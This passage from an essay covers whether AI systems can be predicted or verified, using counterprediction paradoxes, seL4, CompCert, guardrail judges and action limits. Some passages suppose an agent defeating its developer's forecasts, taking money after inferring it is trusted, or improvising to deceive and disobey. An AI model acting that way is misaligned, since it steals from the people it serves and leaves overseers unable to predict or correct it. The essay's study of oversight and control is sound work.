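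This dispute concerns what deciders can think about their own choices, so it matters less for AI than it might seem. Lloyd's wife could predict his lunch whether or not he could. The experiments in which language models predicted their own answers also suggest that limited self-prediction is possible.

### Forecasts that the agent can find out

An agent can be easy to predict and still defeat every forecast that it hears. Consider a robot with a two-line program:

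1. If the announced forecast is "left", turn right.
2. Otherwise, turn left.

If someone predicts "left" aloud, the robot turns right, and if she predicts "right", it turns left. Every announced prediction is wrong, but the robot is completely predictable. An onlooker who hears her say "left" can privately write down "right" and be correct every time. If nobody says anything, he can write "left" and also be correct.

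Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, asks what would happen if a being that knew the position and momentum of every particle had to reveal its forecast to such a device. The being could know how the device would respond to each possible announcement, but no announcement would be true. Takács takes the paradox to show that no omniscient predictor can exist and that determinism contradicts itself. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, thinks it shows only that nobody can predict something while acting to disprove the prediction. The robot example supports Syrakos's view, since the robot follows fixed rules and the silent onlooker predicts it perfectly.

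Published forecasts can also come true even when people react to them. Suppose 60 per cent of voters favour a candidate, but for each point by which a published forecast of her share exceeds 50, a quarter of a point switch to her opponent. If a pollster publishes 60, she will get only 57.5 per cent, but a forecast of 58 will be exactly right. The economist Herbert Simon showed that such a self-consistent forecast often exists.

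The method fails if the reaction has a sudden jump. If 15 per cent of voters desert the candidate whenever a forecast puts her above 50 per cent, she gets 45 per cent after any such forecast and 60 per cent after any other, so no published figure will be right. *Fixed points and free will* applies the same reasoning to an agent that is told the probability of each of its options. The agent can defy every announcement only if it responds discontinuously, which is easy to program, as the robot shows.

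In 1950 Karl Popper used Gödel's work to argue that a computer can't fully predict itself. In 1960 Donald MacKay argued that a person would not be obliged to believe a forecast of her choice before she made it, even if the forecast was correct, because believing it would change the brain state it was based on. Neither argument rules out a forecast that someone else makes and keeps secret.

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that keeping a prediction secret from its subject might not be enough to keep it true. He imagined a person whose strongest wish is to avoid being predicted, who knows everything the predictor knows and who has time to work out what follows from it. If the information implies that she will choose A, she can work this out without hearing the forecast and choose B, which makes the forecast false. Scriven noted that this also applies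 to rates, since a person who works out that the forecast is "A on 30 per cent of occasions" can choose A on 70 per cent of them. He also pointed out that a computer could easily have the same motive.

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that this argument tacitly assumes the predictor and the avoider can both finish their calculations. But each has to work out all of the other's calculations, and if each needs at least one more step than the other, they can't both finish. If only the predictor finishes, his forecast is right, and if only the avoider finishes, the predictor has to guess. So for any given predictor there could be an avoider who defeats him, but it doesn't follow that one avoider could defeat every predictor.

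For AI, much therefore depends on who has more computing power and information. A developer testing a fixed model before release is in a strong position, because she can run many copies of it and keep the results to herself. Her position would be much weaker if the system could calculate faster than her tools and had access to her records, though it would still need some reason to act against her predictions.

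Acting on a forecast can also reveal it to the person or system it is about. In Scriven's example, an insurer refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The driver learns what the insurer expects, and may drive more carefully and prove the insurer wrong. An agent that behaved well because it had learned that people expected it to behave badly would do no harm. It would be more worrying if an agent was given access to a bank account, inferred that people expected it to be honest, and then took the money.

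## Can a general system be built to be predictable?

Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, but engineers who need to know what a program will do can write it in a way that they, or a tool, can check. They have done this for decades with ordinary software, and several researchers want to do the same with AI.

### Checkers that reject good programs

A type checker looks at the kinds of value a program handles, such as numbers and text, and rejects any program that might apply an operation to the wrong kind. Suppose a program sets x to 5 if n × 0 = 0, and to the word "five" otherwise, and then adds 1 to x. This always works, because n × 0 is always 0. But the checker doesn't evaluate the arithmetic, so it rejects the program because x could be a word.

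A static analyser also examines code without running it, but it can follow some of the arithmetic. A simple one tracks the range of each variable. If x is between 0 and 10 and the program sets y to x − x, the analyser calculates that y is between −10 and 10, although y is always 0. If the program then divides by y + 5, the analyser warns of a division by zero that can never happen.

Both tools are sound but incomplete, which Rice's theorem allows. False alarms can be rare if people write programs with the analyser in mind. In 2003 the analyser Astrée showed that 132,000 lines of flight-control software for the Airbus A340 would never divide by zero or make certain similar errors. Astrée's developers had adapted it to that type of software, which avoids features that are hard to analyse.

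When a checker rejects a good program, the programmer can usually rewrite a few lines until it passes. A language model has no such lines, so if it failed a check like this, its developer would have to train it again without knowing whether the new weights would do any better.

### A kernel with a proof

Running every line of a program in tests doesn't show that the program is correct. *seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, gives the example of a program that computes x/y if x is less than y, and y/x otherwise. Testing it with x = 4 and y = 2, and then with x = 8 and y = 16, runs every line but doesn't reveal that the program divides by zero when x = 0 and y = −1.

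In 2009, Klein and colleagues finished proving that a much larger program, the seL4 kernel, does only what its specification allows for every input. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the computer's memory and what other programs may do. The seL4 kernel has about 8,700 lines of code in the programming language C.

The specification leaves some choices open. For instance, it lets the kernel run any ready program, whereas the code picks one by priority. Klein and colleagues defined when a state of the code matches a state of the specification. They proved that if the two match and the code takes a step, the specification allows a step after which they match again. The code therefore stays within the specification however long it runs.

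The proof assumes nothing about the programs that run on the kernel, so it holds even if they are faulty or malicious. The seL4 project has since proved, for some versions of the kernel, that a program can't change data without permission. If a language model ran on one of these versions, it couldn't alter files it had no permission to change, whatever its weights were. This guarantee about a learned system requires neither a list of inputs nor a model of the internals.

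*What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind seL4's proofs, including that the hardware works as modelled and that about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. The proofs also assume that devices with direct access to memory don't overwrite the kernel, so someone has to verify the software that controls them. The chips that run large language models usually have this kind of access. The proof that programs can't learn each other's secrets doesn't cover timing, and a program can sometimes infer a secret from how long an operation takes.

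These assumptions matter in practice. According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional error in the kernel's verified code since 2009, but every kind of unverified code in the kernel has had small defects.

The proof took about 20 person-years, including nine on general tools and methods, while designing and writing the kernel took two and a half. Klein and colleagues also had to avoid several common features of C and limit the proof to a single processor. One later improvement affected less than 5 per cent of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because much of the proof relied on facts that were no longer true.

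### A compiler with an unproved helper

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. CompCert, a compiler for C, comes with a proof that any instructions it produces behave in a way the original program allows. The proof doesn't cover running time or memory use. Leroy reports in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that the work took about three person-years. According to the CompCert manual, the resulting programs run about 10 per cent slower than those from the popular compiler GCC with basic optimisations.

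Leroy didn't prove every part of the compiler correct. The compiler has to decide which variables will share a register, one of the processor's few very fast storage places. Two variables can't share a register if the program needs both at the same time. The method Leroy used to find good arrangements was hard to prove correct, so he wrote a simple checker to inspect each arrangement and proved the checker correct instead. If an arrangement fails, CompCert reports an error and stops.

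This partly answers the objection that the best AI systems are trained rather than assembled from understood parts. A learned system could replace the unproved helper, whatever its weights, as long as someone can write the checker. Mathematicians already use Lean this way to check proofs that language models write.

The checker and its specification still have to be right. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined the errors found in CompCert and two extended versions. None were in the verified parts. Most were in the code that writes out the final instructions, and many of these were ordinary slips that systematic testing could have caught.

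One error was in the description of a processor with an instruction that returns 0 if a program tries to read from an invalid address. The description treated every address outside the program's own blocks of memory as invalid. But the processor makes memory available in whole pages, so an address just past the end of a block may still be valid and contain some other number. The proof succeeded even though it allowed the compiler to rely on a 0 that the processor might not return.

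### Assembling AI from proven parts

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose building AI systems from parts and operations already proved to be safe. Their main example is halting. Each layer of a neural network always finishes its calculation, so any finite stack of layers does too.

Some other properties still hold when parts are combined. If two compilers each preserve a program's behaviour, so does running one after the other, which is how Leroy built up the proof of CompCert. But many safety properties can be lost. Suppose one program can read a company's confidential files but can't send messages, and another can send messages but can't read the files. Neither will leak the files on its own, but if the two are connected, the files may leak. A developer who combines safe parts therefore needs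 a proof that the way she combines them preserves safety.

If a network always halts and its inputs are L bits long, one could in principle test all 2ᴸ of them. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, an earlier preprint by Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), suggests 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable number of steps. A million computers, each performing a billion steps a second, would need about 38 years to perform 2⁸⁰ steps. An 80-bit input holds only about ten letters of text.

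Their other suggestion, a guardrail, is more practical. A program called a judge checks each output and replaces any that fails with a standard reply that passes. Every output then passes the check, even if nobody understands the network, but a reply that is always safe may not exist. Silence, for example, isn't safe if the system's job is to raise an alarm. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge would be the main difficulty in practice.

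An agent runs a network in a loop, so the agent may never halt even though each pass through the network does. The 2024 preprint adds a counter that forces the system to stop after a fixed number of steps. It also discusses penalising the system for running too long, with a penalty greater than any reward it could receive. The counter is much better because it works whatever the network has learned, whereas a network trained with the penalty may still not stop.

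As Melo and colleagues point out, halting makes questions about a system's safety decidable but doesn't make the system safe. Chatbots already halt, so the proposal to require halting mostly solves a problem they don't have. The remaining problem is the number of possible inputs.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more ambitious plan. A developer would need a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier would produce a proof that the AI system meets the specification in the modelled world, or that its chance of failing is below some limit.

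An insulin pump is a simple example. The world model could be equations for how a patient's blood sugar responds to food and insulin. The specification could be that her blood sugar never falls below a certain level. The verifier would have to prove that the pump never delivers enough insulin to lower it past that level, whatever she eats and whatever the sensor readings are.

The plan covers most of Landry's list. The world model describes the possible inputs, the specification states what people want, and the verifier does the comparison. The world model also covers the effects of outputs, which Landry's list leaves out.

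But the proof protects the patient only if the equations describe her body accurately. If an infection changes how she responds to insulin, the pump may harm her even though the theorem still holds. The same problem arose with CompCert's faulty description of a processor, but a patient's body has no manual to check the equations against.

A cautious developer can allow for ignorance by including more possibilities in the world model. The proof of seL4, for example, covers any behaviour by other programs. This would be much harder for a general assistant that writes to people. If the world model allows readers to respond to a message in any way, some of the responses will be disastrous, and the verifier will never approve a message. For the verifier to approve any message, the world model must include assumptions about how people behave, and those may be wrong.

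The specification is also much harder to write for open-ended work. "Blood sugar stays above this level" is precise, but nobody knows how to state precisely what makes a business plan sensible or a biography fair. A developer could instead specify only a list of harms to avoid, which would be enough for a guarantee against those harms but not for a prediction that the work will be good.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began funding work on this approach in 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have produced such a guarantee for a large language model acting in the world. Verifiers for neural networks can't yet handle networks that large, even when the proof doesn't involve a model of the world.

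### Cheaper proofs

Since 2024, AI has made the length of a proof much less of an obstacle. The seL4 project produced about 200,000 lines of proof in 20 person-years, or 10,000 lines per person-year. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, has 17 million lines of Lean and would have taken 1,700 person-years at that rate. The comparison is rough, since the two projects used different proof languages and an AI system may write longer proofs than a person would.

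Software should benefit too, because a proof checker immediately shows whether a model's attempt has worked. Easier proofs would also reduce the work of changing a verified program, which has been one of the main reasons not to verify software that changes often.

They don't help much with deciding what to prove. The seL4 specification took about four person-months, compared with 11 person-years for the proof. Even so, Klein and colleagues made about 300 changes to the specification during the first stage of the proof, many to correct design mistakes. *The Proof*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, warns that a formal proof establishes what people stated, which may not be what they wanted. For a general assistant, the specification would probably take more work than the proof.

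Easily produced proofs do make an old idea called *proof-carrying code* more attractive. A program arrives with a proof that it has some property, and the recipient runs a small checker on the proof before using the program. An AI agent could, for example, rewrite a bank's payment software and attach a proof that transfers never change the total amount of money in the accounts. The bank wouldn't need to trust the agent, though it would need a further proof that the money goes to the right account. Gumbau Mezquita objects that an agent that must prove its actions safe can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long. This problem shrinks as models get better at writing proofs, but only for actions that somebody can specify.

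### Does a guarantee make a system less capable?

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that a system can't have a guarantee of truthfulness and also match human reasoning. They consider systems that can either answer a question or say "don't know", and define three terms:

- a system is *safe* if it never gives a false answer;
- it is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe;
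- it is an *AGI* if it has some chance of solving every problem that a person can provably solve.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can be all three. In the simplest case, a system A always finishes, and its task is to determine whether programs halt. As in Turing's proof, they construct a program G that runs A on G's own code, loops forever if A outputs "halts", and halts if A outputs anything else.

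A safe system therefore can't output "halts", which means G halts. "Doesn't halt" would also be wrong, so A has to output "don't know". But anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and conclude that G halts, so a person can solve a problem that A can't. Training a new version of A to recognise G doesn't help, because the same construction gives a new G for the new version.

They also prove a version with a time limit. For any number of steps T, there is a program that provably doesn't halt within T steps, but A can't report this without running for almost T steps. If T is 10¹⁸, a person could understand the proof in a few minutes, while A would need about 30 years at a billion steps a second.

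A further version allows some mistakes. The system may answer at random, as long as its frequency of answering "halts" is within 25 percentage points of the program's actual chance of halting, and likewise for "doesn't halt". If such a system always finishes, some program provably halts at least 99 per cent of the time, yet the system must always answer "don't know" about it. This limit doesn't affect an auditor, who can run that program many times and count how often it halts.

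The theorems are correct, but the human advantage is fairly small. A person can solve the problem only by assuming that A is safe. If A could answer in full sentences, it could truthfully answer, "If I never give false answers, G halts." A different AI system could also solve the problem outright. People have similar trouble with questions about themselves. For example, nobody can correctly answer yes or no to "Will you answer no to this question?"

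The result is also less discouraging for prediction than it sounds. It assumes a system that never gives a false answer and that people are right to trust, which would be a strong guarantee. Such a system must sometimes answer "don't know", just as a type checker must sometimes reject a good program, but Panigrahy and Sharan accept that it could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

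### Limiting the domain, the duration or the actions

Developers can also make a general-purpose model more predictable by limiting how people use it. Suppose a company uses a language model to decide which invoices to pay, and lets it see only a form with 200 possible suppliers, 10,000 possible amounts and 12 kinds of goods. That makes 24 million possible forms. If the company removed any randomness from the model's answers, it could test every form in under seven hours at 1,000 forms a second. It could then predict every decision exactly and guarantee that none breaks its rules.

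If a company accepted only forms with few enough possible versions to test them all, it would no longer need the model, because it could look up the answers in a table. Adding a comments box with room for ten tokens would give each form 10⁵⁰ versions and make exhaustive testing impossible again. With a looser limit, such as accepting only emails about invoices, the company would still need the model. Next month's emails will probably resemble last month's, so the company can estimate from a sample how often the model will respond in a given way, but it can't guarantee how the model will respond to an email written to trick it.

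Limiting how long an agent runs also helps mainly with predicting rates. If the company restarts its agent after every invoice and erases its notes, each invoice is a separate trial, and nothing the agent read in March can affect what it does in June. But the agent then won't detect that a supplier is slowly raising its prices unless somebody gives it the old invoices. The limit doesn't do much for long-run prediction, because an action that takes a second, such as deleting an archive, can have effects that last for years.

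Another option is to limit how far ahead an agent plans. Gumbau Mezquita points out that the agent would then fail to account for the long-term consequences of its actions. The limit is also hard to impose on a trained model, because developers can stop an agent after 100 steps but have no setting that prevents it from planning beyond that point.

Limits on actions are the best way to get a guarantee. Suppose the company's bank lets the agent pay only the 200 approved suppliers, and no more than £5,000 a day in total. If the bank's software works, the agent can't pay out more than £150,000 in 30 days, whatever is in the invoices and whatever its weights are. This also allows a small long-run prediction, since the limit holds for as long as the bank enforces it. The limit doesn't show how much the agent will spend, or whether suppliers will get tired of dealing with the agent.

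The model can still reason about any subject, but the agent can't pay an urgent bill for £6,000 or hire a new supplier. If the company raised the limit to £1 million a day, the agent could handle almost anything. The guarantee would still hold, but it would be nearly worthless because spending within the limit could bankrupt the company in a day.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) recommends a similar compromise for AI as a whole. Aguirre thinks the main danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and high intelligence, and wants developers to build tools that lack at least one of the three. A system could then be highly capable at one task, or have broad knowledge but act only with people's approval.

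Minai doubts that a heavily restricted agent would be much use. He lists 13 attributes of a capable agent, including creativity, self-motivation and lifelong learning, and argues that even a robot waiter would need all of them. The same attributes would enable an agent to deceive and disobey people. He seems too pessimistic about limited systems, because people find chatbots with fixed weights useful even though they lack lifelong learning. But restrictions do conflict with usefulness when people want an agent to handle situations that nobody has foreseen, because an agent that can improvise in those situations can also improvise in ordinary ones.

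How much limits reduce a system's usefulness therefore depends on the job. An agent that pays invoices needs only a few kinds of action, and its owner can list them. An agent that runs a company would need to sign contracts, hire people and respond to rivals. A list of permitted actions long enough for that job would include many that could ruin the company.
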